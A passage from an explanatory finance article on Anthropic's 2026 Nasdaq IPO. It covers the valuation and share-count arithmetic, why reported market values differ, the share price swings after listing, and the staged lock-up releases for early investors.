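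That would take a 69% fall from the IPO price, but some analysts think the stock is worth even less. In October, the research firm New Constructs said that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). That is about $11 a share, based on the shares outstanding after the IPO. At that price, Series G investors would lose well over half their money.

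### Why the company's value rose more than the share price

Anthropic's valuation rose almost fourfold, from $380 billion in February to about $1.5 trillion at the IPO. The share price rose only 3.2-fold because Anthropic had issued more shares in the meantime.

| | Shares, after the split | Price | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the Series G | 14.7 billion | $25.91 | $380 billion |
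| After the Series H | 16.4 billion | $58.90 | $965 billion |
| After the IPO | about 17.8 billion | $83.00 | about $1.48 trillion |

The first two share counts are the valuation divided by the share price. The last adds the 1.4 billion new shares Anthropic sold in the IPO and the private placement, so it leaves out any stock awards since May.

The number of shares grew by about 21%, so an investor who owned 1% of Anthropic after the Series G owned about 0.82% after the IPO. The value of that stake still rose 3.2-fold, from $3.8 billion to $12.2 billion. Anthropic's valuation rose 3.9-fold because it also included the new shares.

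### Why published market values differ

On 11 and 12 November, EconoTimes published headlines valuing Anthropic at $1.02 trillion and $1.5 trillion. Both figures are reasonable, but they differ because they include different shares.

After the IPO, Anthropic had about 7.73 billion Class A shares and 5.64 billion Class N shares, according to prospectus figures cited in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

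| Shares counted | Number | Value at $83 | Value at $121 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class A only | 7.73 billion | $0.64 trillion | $0.94 trillion |
| Class A and Class N | 13.37 billion | $1.11 trillion | $1.62 trillion |
| Both, with options, staff stock units and notes | about 17.8 billion | about $1.48 trillion | about $2.15 trillion |

The lowest figure leaves out the non-voting stock held by Amazon, Google and other business partners, so it is a poor measure of the company's value. Websites that automatically multiply the share price by the number of listed shares may still show it.

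The middle figure is market value as usually defined. The $1.02 trillion headline figure was also a market value, calculated at the top of the original price range and with the smaller number of shares first planned.

February's $380 billion valuation included shares that Anthropic had not yet issued, so it should be compared with the valuation based on the widest share count. The $1.11 trillion valuation is 2.9 times the February figure, but each share had become 3.2 times as valuable. Comparing those two valuations would therefore imply that the number of shares had fallen, even though Anthropic had kept issuing stock.

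### The share price since the listing

Anthropic went public during a sharp fall in AI stocks, and its own price swung widely in the first two weeks.

| Date | Price | Compared with the IPO price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | +6% |
| Lowest point, week of 23 November | $73.85 | −11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
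| 3 December, close | about $121 | +46% |
| 4 December, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44 | +38% |

On the first day, major US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows because investors were worried about AI, according to a Guardian report cited in *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The S&P 500 and the Dow Jones fell further the next day, and both reached a correction, a drop of at least 10% from a recent high, according to *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink* (Venema, 2026).

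Anthropic's shares fell to a low of $73.85, then recovered to close at $106.45 after a 16% gain in one day, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), which takes the later price from CNBC. An investor who bought in the IPO and sold at the low would have lost 11%, while a Series G investor would still have had a large gain.

The rise continued until 4 December. The stock reached a record $124.17 that morning and then fell to $114.44 within 17 minutes of the market's opening, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 in *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). The lower price was 5.45% below the previous day's close, which implies a close of about $121.

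Technology shares closed the day more than 3.8% lower, and Nvidia lost 7.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target.

Investors can read OpenAI's trouble as a sign that its customers are moving to Claude, which would help Anthropic, or that businesses are reaching the limit of what they will spend on AI, which would hurt Anthropic as well. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) describes a deeper worry about whether AI can produce enough profit and productivity to justify the spending on chips and data centres.

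Anthropic's share price rose by nearly two-thirds between its low in late November and its record in early December without new evidence about its sales, because the company published no accounts in that time. One possible cause of the rise is the stock's entry into the Nasdaq-100 index, which 钛媒体 reports will happen on 21 December. Funds that track the index will have to buy the shares, and other investors may have bought early to sell to them. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German news report, also predicts that joining the index will support the price.

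The shares sold in the IPO and those that staff could sell immediately made up about 11% of the outstanding stock. Having so few shares available to trade makes large price swings more likely. The $121 price was what buyers would pay for a small part of the company, so Series G investors as a group could not have sold all their stock at that price, even if they had been allowed to.

### When early investors can sell

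Early investors could not cash out immediately through the listing. The co-founders appear to have been the only sellers in the IPO, and lock-up agreements covered about 15.5 billion other shares, including those that staff and noteholders had yet to receive. Underwriters ask for such agreements to keep existing owners from selling large numbers of shares before trading has settled.

Many lock-ups end for everyone on one day, often about six months after an IPO. Anthropic's ends in stages, which MarketWatch lists from the prospectus:

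| Date | Shares released for sale |
| --- | --- |
| 19 November 2026 | up to 315 million, held by staff, former staff and non-founder directors |
| 15 December 2026 | up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | up to 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | up to 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | up to 353 million |
| After the results for 2026 | about 1.7 billion |

The first release of locked-up shares was for people who had worked for Anthropic. They could sell no more than 10% of their combined locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes. More shares can be sold after each set of quarterly results, until every holder can sell.

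An investor who put $1 billion into the Series G would now own 38.6 million shares. The four releases from December to February cover about 8% of the locked-up stock. If each holder can sell the same proportion, this investor could sell about 3.3 million shares by 2 February. At $121 each, those shares would bring in roughly $400 million, less than half what the investor paid a year earlier. The rest of the return depends on the share price later in 2027.

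Michael Kramer, an investor who wrote the MarketWatch article, thinks the growing supply of shares could push the price down for a year. The stock rose 37% in the two weeks after his article, but that doesn't refute him, because the releases that worried him most had not begun. The dates are public, so buyers may already have allowed for the releases, but they cannot know how many holders will sell.

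Some of the largest investors probably won't sell soon. GIC has said it will remain a shareholder after the IPO, and Amazon and Google have business reasons to keep their stakes. Venture funds are more likely to sell or to hand shares to their own backers, who can then decide whether to sell.
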